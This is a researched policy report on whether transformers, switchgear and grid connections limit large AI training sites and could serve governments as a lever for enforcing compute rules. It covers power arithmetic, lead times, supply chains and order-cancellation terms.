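# Electrical equipment as a limit on large AI training sites and as a means of enforcing compute rules

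## Compute rules and the electrical equipment of a training site

Compute governance means steering or restricting the development of artificial intelligence through the hardware and facilities it needs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers train the most capable systems at training sites, which are single data centres or campuses of several. Writing on compute governance deals mostly with chips, but a large training site also needs as much electricity as a city. That electricity passes from the grid to the chips through a chain of heavy equipment, chiefly transformers and switchgear, for which buyers now wait years. It takes some engineering and arithmetic to begin assessing whether that wait holds back AI training and whether governments could use it to enforce rules on training.

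### Why compute, and how far the reasons carry over

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable and has a concentrated supply chain. A government can use these properties to see who is building what, direct resources towards some projects and away from others, and respond when someone breaks a rule. The argument is about chips, but transformers and switchgear have the same four properties to varying degrees.

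Large training runs are easy to detect because of their size. A run occupies thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields, with large cooling and power systems, and the owner has to obtain permits to build it. The electrical equipment at large sites is also easy to detect, because the substation usually stands in the open and shows up in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues caution that an observer who has found a data centre still does not know which models its owner trains there, or how much of the work inside is AI. The same limit applies when the observer finds the site through its electrical equipment.

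Chips are easy to quantify, since a regulator can count them and look up how fast each one runs. Transformers are as easy to count, and each has a power rating, but the amount of computation that a given rating supports varies severalfold. Chips are also excludable, which means that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. Electrical equipment is only partly excludable, because a utility's refusal to connect a site doesn't stop the owner from generating power there.

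Chips stand out most for how concentrated their supply is. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, produces. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Transformers fit this pattern worst, since manufacturers in many countries build them and none dominates the market as ASML does.

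In early 2024, the electrical equipment of a training site was easy to overlook. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA chips that would draw a little over 25 megawatts (MW). *Compute at Scale*, a survey of data centres by Pilz and Heim (2023), put a typical new data centre close to that, at about 20 MW. Sastry and colleagues do include energy infrastructure among the things outsiders can use to estimate an actor's compute, but using it to withhold compute needs a separate argument.

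### From the transmission line to the chip

A line from the transmission grid typically brings power to a large site at a hundred thousand volts or more, but the chips work at about one volt. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages, divides the supply among buildings and cuts it off when there is a fault.

The line ends at a substation, the yard that holds the high-voltage equipment. Until the substation is ready, the site cannot take power from the grid. Some developers start behind the meter, using gas turbines or other generators on their own side of the grid connection. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* notes that even these sites almost always connect to the grid at some point, so on-site generation usually delays the need for a substation rather than removing it.

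Circuit breakers protect the other equipment in the yard by opening within a fraction of a second of a short circuit. Without them, a single fault could destroy the transformer and disturb the wider grid, so no utility would agree to start supplying power to the site. A developer who has all the other equipment may therefore still have to wait for breakers.

A large power transformer reduces transmission voltage to a medium voltage, commonly some tens of thousands of volts. It is custom-built, usually rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, and has sets of copper windings around a shared steel core. The ratio of turns between the windings determines the ratio between the voltages. Without the transformer, the equipment inside the site cannot use the power that reaches its boundary. Large sites run several transformers in parallel, so one missing unit removes only part of the capacity.

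Medium-voltage switchgear, a row of steel cabinets holding breakers and switches, then splits the supply into separate feeders for the buildings and lets operators isolate one feeder for repair while the others stay live. Without switchgear, power can't get from the yard to the buildings. Smaller transformers at each building lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts. A site has many of these, so if one is missing, a block of servers has no power but the rest can run.

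Batteries and diesel generators provide power during outages. The batteries, called an uninterruptible power supply, take over when the grid fails. Pilz and Heim explain that the generators start if the outage lasts longer than a couple of minutes. A site with neither can still train a model, but it loses work at each interruption because the developer has to restart the run from its last saved state. Developers may already be accepting these losses, as Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls far below a site's peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centres.

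The next conversion happens in the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 system contains 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kW. Its power shelves convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and pass it to the servers along a metal bar. NVIDIA fits twice as many shelves as the rack needs, so half of them can fail without stopping it. If they all fail, that rack stops. Power demand rises and falls sharply during training because thousands of chips compute and pause together. For the newer GB300 racks, NVIDIA has added energy storage to the power supplies to keep those swings from passing straight through to the grid.

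Nearly all of this power ends up as heat. Pilz and Heim estimate that cooling takes 10 to 30 percent of a data centre's electricity. When cooling fails, the chips soon have to slow down or switch off, so a missing chiller can delay a building much as a missing transformer can.

Any of these gaps is expensive because it leaves computing hardware idle. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. Transformers and switchgear are part of the $12 billion, but one missing piece of electrical equipment can leave much of the $26 billion of hardware unused.

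### From FLOP to megawatts to transformers

Researchers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a way to estimate that total from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Peak FLOP per second is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. European Commission guidelines let developers estimate their compute from hardware this way as long as the error stays within 30 percent, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

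Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the developer trains one model on all of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 percent utilisation, the training run uses about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power demand by multiplying the rated power of the chip by the number of chips, then by one factor for the rest of the computing equipment and another for cooling and losses. Assuming 1.8 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the computing equipment for 100,000 chips needs 180 MW. A factor of 1.2 for cooling and losses, Epoch AI's default for the big cloud companies (it uses 1.4 for others), brings the site's total to 216 MW. A transformer's MVA rating has to be slightly higher than the MW it delivers, because the voltage and current in an alternating-current system are a little out of step. At a ratio of 0.95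 MW per MVA, the site needs 227 MVA, or about 230.

The site needs three 100 MVA transformers, and a fourth serves as a spare. The spare is consistent with NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which advises customers to install the company's systems in data centres with no single point of failure.

The speed in this example matches NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Epoch AI warns that NVIDIA normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the multiplications, and that these are double the speeds that apply to most work. Halving the listed speed gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, which matches the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure without sparsity. The example's power figure is a little low. A GB200 rack at 120 kW uses 1.67 kW per GPU, or 1.9 kW with the 14 percent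 that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment, and SemiAnalysis puts the GB300 at 2.12 kW "all-in". Even if the SemiAnalysis figure leaves out cooling, the site comes to 268 MVA, which three transformers can still carry.

Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, is in full production. NVIDIA rates each Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, this time without sparsity. With 100,000 Rubin GPUs, the same run would total 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

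Rubin's power demand is harder to estimate. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of the GPUs into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per GPU including the rest of the site's load. That figure depends on both warm-water cooling and software that moves unused power between racks. NVIDIA says training leaves less room for such savings than inference, the everyday running of a finished model. A Rubin rack is rated at 227 kW at its highest power setting, and a site designed to run every rack at that rating needs twice the power of the Blackwell example. The table compares the three cases, each with 100,000 chips. Its last column adds 14 percent to the rack rating for other computing equipment and then 20 percent for cooling and losses.

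| | Blackwell | Rubin, NVIDIA's site figure | Rubin, racks at full rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s, 16-bit) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Compute in 100 days at 35% utilisation (FLOP) | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Site power per chip | 2.16 kW | 2.5 kW | 4.3 kW |
| Site power | 216 MW | 250 MW | 431 MW |
| Transformer capacity needed | 227 MVA | 263 MVA | 454 MVA |
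| 100 MVA transformers, plus one spare | 3 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 5 + 1 |

A real Rubin site would probably fall between the last two columns, because a rack's rating is the maximum power that planners allow for, and its actual draw may be lower.

The number format can matter more than the generation of chip. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, in which a Blackwell chip is twice as fast as in 16-bit and a Rubin chip more than four times as fast. If an outsider knows only that a site draws 216 MW and that its owner has trained one model there for 100 days, estimates of the compute used can differ by a factor of ten. With Blackwell chips, 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilisation, the run comes to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same electrical equipment but Rubin chips at 2.5 kW each, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, it comes to 6.5 ×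 10²⁷ FLOP.

The length of the run is also uncertain. Transformers limit the rate of computation but not the total. If only one of the three working transformers in the Blackwell example arrived, it could deliver about 95 MW, enough for some 44,000 chips, and the developer could still complete the same 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 227 days instead of 100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, would not require a large transformer at all, since it would need only about 1,300 Blackwell chips and less than 3 MW for 100 days.

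### The largest sites today

A 216 MW site would have been very large in 2023, when Pilz and Heim estimated that between 110 and 225 data centres of any kind exceeded 100 MW. It is now much smaller than the largest AI sites. In late November 2026, the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *data centers* page lists its computing equipment alone at 1,246 MW. The next largest were New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses (1,037 MW); Oracle's Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas (824 MW); Meta's Prometheus (676 MW); and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW).

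Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to such figures, so Colossus 2 would need roughly 1,500 to 1,900 MW at full capacity. If all of that power came through 100 MVA transformers, the site would need 16 to 20 of them, not counting spares. The site's chips have the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an older NVIDIA model. A single training run that used the whole site for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 35 percent utilisation, could reach almost 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In practice, a run may use only part of a site, and owners can divide a site among several users.

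The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the top two sites differ by less than that factor.

The 99 sites in the database have a total of 15.7 GW of computing equipment, or 20.4 GW with overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The sites' average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the global total is probably much larger.

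Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends hold, the computation available from each megawatt at the largest sites will double in about two years, and a government rule written in megawatts would permit twice as much training over that time. The largest project under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028.

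### Two claims that can come apart

The size of these sites and the years their equipment takes to arrive do not by themselves show that governments have a means of controlling AI. That inference combines two separate claims.

One claim is that electrical equipment limits training, meaning that developers train later or train smaller models because transformers, switchgear and grid connections arrive late or because somebody cancels an order. Long waiting lists do not prove this, because a developer can order early, generate power on site or train for longer, and might run out of chips or money before it runs short of transformers. Pilz and Heim judged in 2023 that even explosive demand for AI was unlikely to push the growth of global data-centre capacity above 40 percent a year, because of bottlenecks in the many specialised inputs. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months.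 This does not refute their estimate, which was for the world total, but it does suggest that a few developers have found ways to get the equipment or to do without some of it.

The other claim is that governments could use the equipment to enforce rules on AI training. To do so, officials would need to know which orders belong to which training site, have the legal power to stop a delivery or a connection, and be able to judge from megawatts whether a training run breaks the rule. A shortage does not guarantee any of this. If it affects hospitals, factories and AI developers alike, it may slow training without letting a regulator choose whose training it slows. Enforcement also does not strictly need a shortage, since a government with authority over grid connections might be able to refuse to connect a site that breaks the rules even if transformers were plentiful.

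## Why transformers and switchgear take years to arrive

American buyers who ordered a large power transformer in mid-2025 faced an average wait of about two and a half years, up from about one year in 2021. Factories still build transformers in much the same way, so most of the added time probably comes from queues for a place in a factory's schedule and for steel and parts. Switchgear arrives sooner, but buyers still wait most of a year.

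### From design to delivery

Manufacturers design large power transformers to each buyer's specification, which covers the input and output voltages, the power rating, the acceptable energy losses and the short-circuit currents the unit must survive. ARPA-E (2026), the US government's agency for advanced energy research, estimates that manufacturers make only about 1.3 units of each design. They therefore have to make new drawings and repeat the checks for almost every order, and a buyer whose transformer is late can rarely take one built for somebody else.

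Construction starts with the core. Workers stack it from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon, as AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* describes. The steel mill aligns the metal's crystals so that it magnetises easily in one direction, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Other workers wind insulated copper conductor into coils and lower them over the core. They do much of the winding by hand because the coils differ from one design to the next.

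The factory then adds parts, such as bushings and tap changers, that it often buys from specialist suppliers. Bushings are insulated columns that carry the current through the wall of the steel tank. A tap changer is a switch that changes how many turns of the winding are in use to keep the output voltage steady when the grid's voltage drifts. Because moisture weakens the insulation, the assembly dries in an oven for days before workers seal it in its tank and fill the tank with oil. In the final tests, engineers apply voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If the insulation fails, the factory may have to take the unit apart.

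The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons. Hauliers need special rail wagons or road trailers to move them, as well as permission for the route. A crew then has to refit the bushings and refill the oil on site. The 100 MVA units that a training site might use are much lighter, but hauliers still have to move them as heavy loads.

### What holds up output

The best-documented material shortage is of grain-oriented steel, which is used in transformer cores. Only one mill in the United States makes it, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), and ChinaTalk's *Gridlocked* adds that the mill cannot meet domestic demand. Transformer makers can import the steel or buy finished cores abroad, so the mill's capacity limits American production more than world production. Recycling scrap does little to ease the shortage, because ordinary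 remelting destroys the steel's crystal alignment.

Tap changers may be a tighter limit for some orders. There are anecdotal reports of factories being quoted three to five years for tap-changer parts, which is longer than the average customer waits for a whole transformer.

Labour and factory space are harder to measure. Utilities told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that their most pressing problem with large power transformers was supply-chain constraints, including limited manufacturing capacity and shortages of workers and materials. A new production line needs winding machines, drying ovens, a high-voltage test hall and workers who have learned to wind and assemble coils for designs they may build only once.

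Manufacturers have also been reluctant to expand. ChinaTalk traces this partly to the 2000s, when transformer production rose with the American housing market and many firms left the business after the crash. Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, told Semafor that "nobody wants to overinvest". *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy adds transformer capacity only when it has customers to back the investment. Schierenbeck also said that technology companies are more willing to accept standard designs. They could therefore wait less time than a utility that insists on its own specification, since a factory can build several identical units from one set of drawings.

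Some brokers doubt that the shortage is real, and told Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that buyers create much of the problem themselves through narrow purchasing habits. A buyer who considers unfamiliar suppliers may well get a transformer sooner than average wait times suggest. But purchasing habits alone seem unlikely to explain why both prices and waits have risen across the market.

### How long buyers wait, and what they pay

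Waits for transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft from NIAC, the council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Waits for large transformers ranged from 80 to 210 weeks, and one American plant was quoting five years.

The research firm Wood Mackenzie surveys lead times every quarter, and its *Making the Connection* (2025) reported an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, 10 weeks less than in the previous quarter. Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power station's output to grid voltage, took 143 weeks, also a slight improvement. Reuters put the wait at over 160 weeks in July 2026. If that figure measures the same thing as the 128-week average, waits grew by about 25% in about a year. Estimates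 of "up to four years", such as the consultancy PwC's in pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), describe the longest waits, not typical ones.

With an average wait of 128 weeks, equipment ordered at the end of June 2025 would arrive in December 2027. If the record for power at a single AI site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow almost eightfold in that time. A developer who orders equipment only after choosing a site and its size will therefore struggle to keep up. According to pv magazine, some buyers now pay for production slots before they have a final location.

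Demand has grown fastest for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that US demand for them has risen by 274 percent since 2019, compared with 116 percent for other power transformers. This means that demand for step-up transformers has almost quadrupled, although Fortune describes it as having "nearly tripled". Prices have risen by roughly 80 percent in five years, according to pv magazine. Data centres are only one source of demand, alongside new power stations, the electrification of transport and industry, and the replacement of old units.

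New factories will take years to help. Hitachi Energy expects to open a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in 2028, and Siemens Energy has raised its investment in a transformer factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $421 million. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy will also build a $528 million factory in Gallman, Mississippi, and start production there in 2029. That factory would make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA, including the 100 MVA size used at a training site. Schierenbeck said in January 2026 that the $1 billion of American capacity Hitachi Energy then planned to add would probably not close the gap between supply and demand.

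### Switchgear and circuit breakers

The average wait for switchgear was 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. That was about a third of the wait for a power transformer and slightly shorter than in the previous quarter. Manufacturers assemble medium-voltage switchgear from repeated modules, commonly with each breaker inside a sealed vacuum chamber. The equipment needs no electrical-steel core and can travel in sections on ordinary lorries.

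High-voltage circuit breakers for the substation are more specialised. They have to interrupt a fault at a hundred thousand volts or more, often in a chamber of pressurised insulating gas, and the factory has to test them at those voltages. An average for all switchgear is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer will wait for them. *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, a commentary by the energy researchers Bazilian and Baker in the Cobb County Courier, lists switchgear, including circuit breakers, among the equipment with delays similar to those for transformers. This is hard to reconcile with 44 weeks unless Bazilian and Baker mainly had high-voltage equipment in mind.

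RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* places circuit breakers and large power transformers among the most vulnerable components of the transmission system. Its index combines indicators such as supplier concentration and trade volatility, so it measures how vulnerable supply is to disruption rather than how long buyers wait. Generation equipment generally scored as more vulnerable than transmission equipment.

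### A forecast of shortages to 2030

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (*Cell Reports Sustainability*, November 2026), Johns Hopkins University engineers Yao and Dvorkin estimate when American demand for transformers and power electronics will exceed supply. The power electronics include solar farm inverters and uninterruptible power supplies for data centres. Yao and Dvorkin also mention a fourfold rise in transformer lead times to as much as two years, which news reports have repeated. That figure comes from a report on distribution transformers, the smaller units near homes and businesses, so it does not conflict with the longer averages for power transformers.

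The model first works out how much equipment the country will need, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA). Power passes through several transformers on its way to a customer, so each GW of new generation requires 5.67 GVA of them: 1.1 at the power station, 2.25 in the transmission grid and 2.32 in local distribution. Each GW of data-centre demand needs another 1.25 GVA of the data centre's own transformers. The model then adds replacements for old equipment, using the probability that a unit has failed by age t:

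**F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]**

For transformers, the optimistic values are α = 49.6 years and β = 4.6, so half of the units installed in a given year fail by about age 46. With the pessimistic values, half fail by age 39.

Manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin estimate supply from raw materials. One GVA of grid transformers takes 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper, while one GVA of data-centre transformers takes 446 tons of steel and 280 tons of copper. They use production and trade statistics to estimate how much of each material will be available, and their model sets equipment output as high as those materials allow. When materials run short, the model keeps the different types of equipment in proportion for as long as possible, then prioritises grid transformers, followed by equipment for power generation, and lastly equipment for data centres and vehicle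 chargers.

Electricity demand grows by 1.8 percent a year in the baseline scenario and by 2.8 percent in the high-growth scenario, which has more data centres and electric vehicles. Two variants build on the high-growth scenario. In one, material supplies from less predictable trading partners fall by 70 percent. In the other, grid operators adjust the load on each transformer to its actual condition, which reduces the number of new transformers they need by 10 percent. The table gives the shortfalls in 2030, assuming the optimistic lifetimes.

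| Scenario | Shortfall in all equipment | Shortfall in grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 GVA (16.0%) | none |
| High growth | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth with trade disruption | 343 GVA (36.2%) | 185 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth with adjusted transformer loads | 194 GVA (22.3%) | 33 GVA (5.0%) |

The paper's 36 percent is the shortage of all the equipment combined, including transformers. Some press reports give it as the shortage of equipment other than transformers, which would be short by about 76 percent.

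The baseline finding that transformer supply holds up applies only to grid transformers. Yao and Dvorkin count data-centre transformers separately, and in the same scenario these fall short by about half in 2027 and by 40 percent in 2030. That shortage arises largely because the model assigns materials to data centres last. Dvorkin expects the market to do the opposite. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes him as saying that the first transformers will go to whoever can pay the highest premium. If AI developers outbid utilities, the utilities and their customers will bear more of the shortage, and training sites may face little of it.

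He has also said that transformer shortages are likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). The baseline scenario doesn't support this for grid transformers, though a scenario between the baseline and the most aggressive growth might.

Tuddenham reports that data centres could account for as much as two-thirds of the equipment shortfall. That share makes sense only if it includes the power stations and grid transformers that the country would have to add to supply the data centres. In the high-growth scenario, equipment inside data centres and vehicle chargers together account for only 42 of the 270 missing GVA, or about 15 percent.

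The model is a weak guide to the size and timing of the shortage. It shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, whereas Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers fell 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that they leave out factory throughput and lead times, so real supply could be lower than the materials allow. They also treat steel as a single material, with 79 percent of the 2030 supply coming from the United States, so the model does not show the dependence on one mill for core steel.

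Some of the paper's figures are also difficult to reconcile. At 66 tons of copper per GVA, the grid transformers built in 2030 in the model's high-growth scenario would need about 42,000 tons, but the paper puts all the copper for manufacturing this equipment at 9,200 tons that year. Imports may explain part of the difference, since imported transformers already contain their copper. Even under the model's own assumptions, varying the share of materials that goes to this equipment within its historical range moves the total shortfall in 2030 from 21 to 37 percent.

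### How much comes from China

Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports make up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers, but two widely cited figures give very different impressions of China's part in it. Bloomberg, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports that the US imported over 8,000 high-power transformers from China in 2025. Rystad Energy, a Norwegian research firm, puts China's share of US transformer imports at 3 percent by value.

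Both figures can be right, because a count gives a small transformer the same weight as a 400-ton one. If all 8,000 were 100 MVA units, they would total 800 GVA, more than three times what Yao and Dvorkin estimate the United States needed in 2025 for every type of equipment in their study. Most of them must be much smaller, even though the count calls them "high-power". China's share is lower by value because large, expensive machines then carry more weight, and it is lower still if Chinese units are cheaper than others of the same size. The count is better for judging how many projects might be waiting for a Chinese transformer, while the value share is better for judging how much of the country's import spending depends on China.

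Neither figure includes Chinese steel or components in transformers assembled elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the US agency that administers export controls, described Mexico as a significant manufacturer of transformers. Customs statistics generally record a transformer made there as Mexican even if some of its parts came from China.

A site with no Chinese transformer in its substation may still depend on China for the lithium-ion batteries that data centres use for backup power and on-site storage. Rystad puts China's share of American imports of these batteries at 50 percent. In RAND's scenarios, disruption to battery components would reduce the effective capacity of on-site power systems by about 8 percent by 2030.

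## What happens when an equipment order is cancelled

A buyer who waits two and a half years for a transformer pays for it in stages, and cancelling costs more at each stage. The factory usually has other customers who would take the cancelled order's place in its schedule. A cancellation can therefore set one developer back a year without reducing the number of transformers that reach the market.

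### What a buyer pays, and what it loses by cancelling

Many buyers first pay the manufacturer to reserve a production slot and sign the purchase contract later. Oglethorpe Power, an electricity supplier in the US state of Georgia, signed a reservation with the turbine maker GE Vernova in late 2024 for an order that GE Vernova expected to book in 2025. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that buyers of behind-the-meter power systems now commonly prepay 10 to 15 percent to hold a place in the queue. This figure comes from industry contacts, and the article gives none for transformers. A buyer who withdraws before signing the purchase contract loses the prepayment if the reservation agreement makes it non-refundable.

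A purchase contract follows the reservation. For example, the *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2026) of Virginia Transformer Corp, an American manufacturer, require the buyer to pay 30 percent of the price with the order, 30 percent when the company submits its design drawings, and 40 percent when the transformer ships. The charge for cancelling rises as the work advances.

| Stage | Share of price paid so far | Charge for cancelling |
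|---|---|---|
| Order entered | 30% | 30% |
| Drawings submitted | 60% | 45% |
| Manufacturing under way | 60% | 45%, plus materials committed and work completed |
| Built and tested, not yet shipped | 60% | same formula, so probably close to the full price |

A buyer who cancels after the drawings but before manufacturing starts has paid 60 percent of the price and owes 45 percent, so it should get 15 percent back. Once the factory has committed to steel and copper for the unit, the buyer also pays for those.

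Postponing an order is also expensive. If the buyer delays the schedule by more than 20 days, Virginia Transformer Corp charges 30 percent of the order's value, which it can take from payments already made. It does not allow schedule changes once work on the windings has started. It will not postpone delivery more than six months beyond the original shipping date. If the buyer still hasn't released the transformer by then, the company treats the order as cancelled, so a site that falls far enough behind can lose its transformer.

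After the factory test, the buyer can put off shipment for 14 days. Storage then costs 2.5 percent of the transformer's value every 30 days, plus a $25,000 handling fee. Storage charges would take about a year to reach the 30 percent rescheduling charge, so a developer whose building is late probably does better to let the factory finish the transformer.

These are one seller's standard terms, and buyers can negotiate. When the City of Geneva, Illinois, bought a transformer for about $1.16 million, its staff recommended paying 25 percent with the order, 25 percent when the supplier ordered materials, 40 percent after the factory test and the last 10 percent after the installed unit had passed its tests. The supplier also accepted the city's general terms.

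Charges also vary with the kind of equipment. SEL, which makes protection equipment for power systems, says in its terms of sale that it charges 25 percent of the price if it cancels an order because of the buyer's credit or late payment. The charge for smaller transformers can be trivial. Rex Power Magnetics' *Terms & conditions* set a minimum charge of $250 for a power transformer order that the company has not yet processed, and $2,000 once it has designed a low- or medium-voltage unit.

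Even a 45 percent cancellation charge is small compared with the cost of equipping a training site. On Epoch AI's cost figures, the 216 MW site in the earlier example would hold more than $4 billion of servers and networking equipment. Its developer would have little reason to cancel a transformer order to save part of the price, unless it had abandoned the site or ordered more than it needed.

### Four events that news reports call cancellations

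News reports about cancelled data centres often run together events that affect the equipment queue quite differently.

Sometimes a developer drops a project before ordering anything. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer said the first 300 MW would open in 2026. They found no physical progress in satellite images and no news since the announcement. The developer hasn't formally cancelled Data City, but if it did, transformer makers would probably lose no orders. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most cancelled projects are at this stage.

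A tenant can also cancel a lease while the owner keeps the site and its equipment. Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn as the main tenant of a planned 50 MW data centre in Loughton, England, because of a late grid connection, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. The local grid company is believed to have told the developer, Nscale, that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power, and there is no report that it has cancelled any equipment orders.

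The reason a tenant gives for leaving may not be the only one. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", in some cases citing delays to facilities or power. Quartz's *Microsoft is canceling data center leases, analysts say* adds that the same analysts thought Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed. A company with too much capacity has a reason to blame the power supply, particularly if a delay lets it out of the lease.

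A production slot becomes free only when a buyer ends its contract with the manufacturer. These contract cancellations are much harder to find in public records than dropped projects or cancelled leases.

Unlike a cancellation, a late delivery leaves the order in place. DataOne, a developer building a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. An executive on the project wrote that late deliveries from a few suppliers had extended this to six months. Installation then took longer than planned, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW was complete after ten or eleven months. Late deliveries account for about two months of the six- or seven-month delay, and it isn't clear how much of the late equipment was electrical.

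### Where a vacated slot goes

A simple queue shows who gains and who loses when a buyer cancels. The wait for a new order is:

**wait in years = units on order ÷ units built per year**

Suppose a factory makes 50 transformers a year and has 150 on order, so a new buyer waits three years. New orders arrive as fast as the factory completes old ones, which keeps the queue at 150. After one year, the buyer has 100 transformers ahead of it and two years left to wait. If it cancels and immediately reorders, it goes to the back of the queue, behind the 50 transformers ordered during that year. It then waits another three years, so its transformer arrives four years after the first order.

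A buyer that cancels and reorders a transformer drops behind 50 other buyers and loses a year. Each of those 50 gets a transformer about a week earlier, so together they gain the year that the first buyer lost, and the factory still makes 50 units a year. If the owner of the 216 MW site cancelled and reordered all four of its transformers, the site would lose a year and each buyer behind it would gain about a month. A government order that stopped the purchase would free the same slots for other buyers.

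A loss of supply lengthens the wait for every buyer. Suppose the manufacturers in a market together make 500 units a year and have 1,500 on order, which means a wait of 36 months. If a shortage of core steel cuts output by a tenth, to 450 units a year, the last buyer in the queue waits 40 months, and a buyer halfway along waits 20 months instead of 18. If customers keep ordering 500 units a year, the queue also grows, adding more than a month to the wait each year. If customers instead cancelled a tenth of the orders for good and output stayed at 500 units a year, the wait would fall from 36 months to a little over 32.

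Manufacturers do not have to serve customers in the order they joined the queue. They may offer a cancelled order's production slot to the highest bidder, which could save that buyer many months without shortening anyone else's wait. Dvorkin expects the first transformers to go to the highest bidders, which suggests that AI developers would often win these slots. A utility's cancelled order could then let a training site start sooner.

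### Cancelled orders on record

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that when a real order is cancelled, the manufacturer gives the production slot to the next buyer, because several large manufacturers are booked three to four years ahead. They cite no particular case, and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to investors and equipment companies. Still, the claim fits the manufacturers' interests, since a factory may be able to charge for the cancellation and then sell the slot again.

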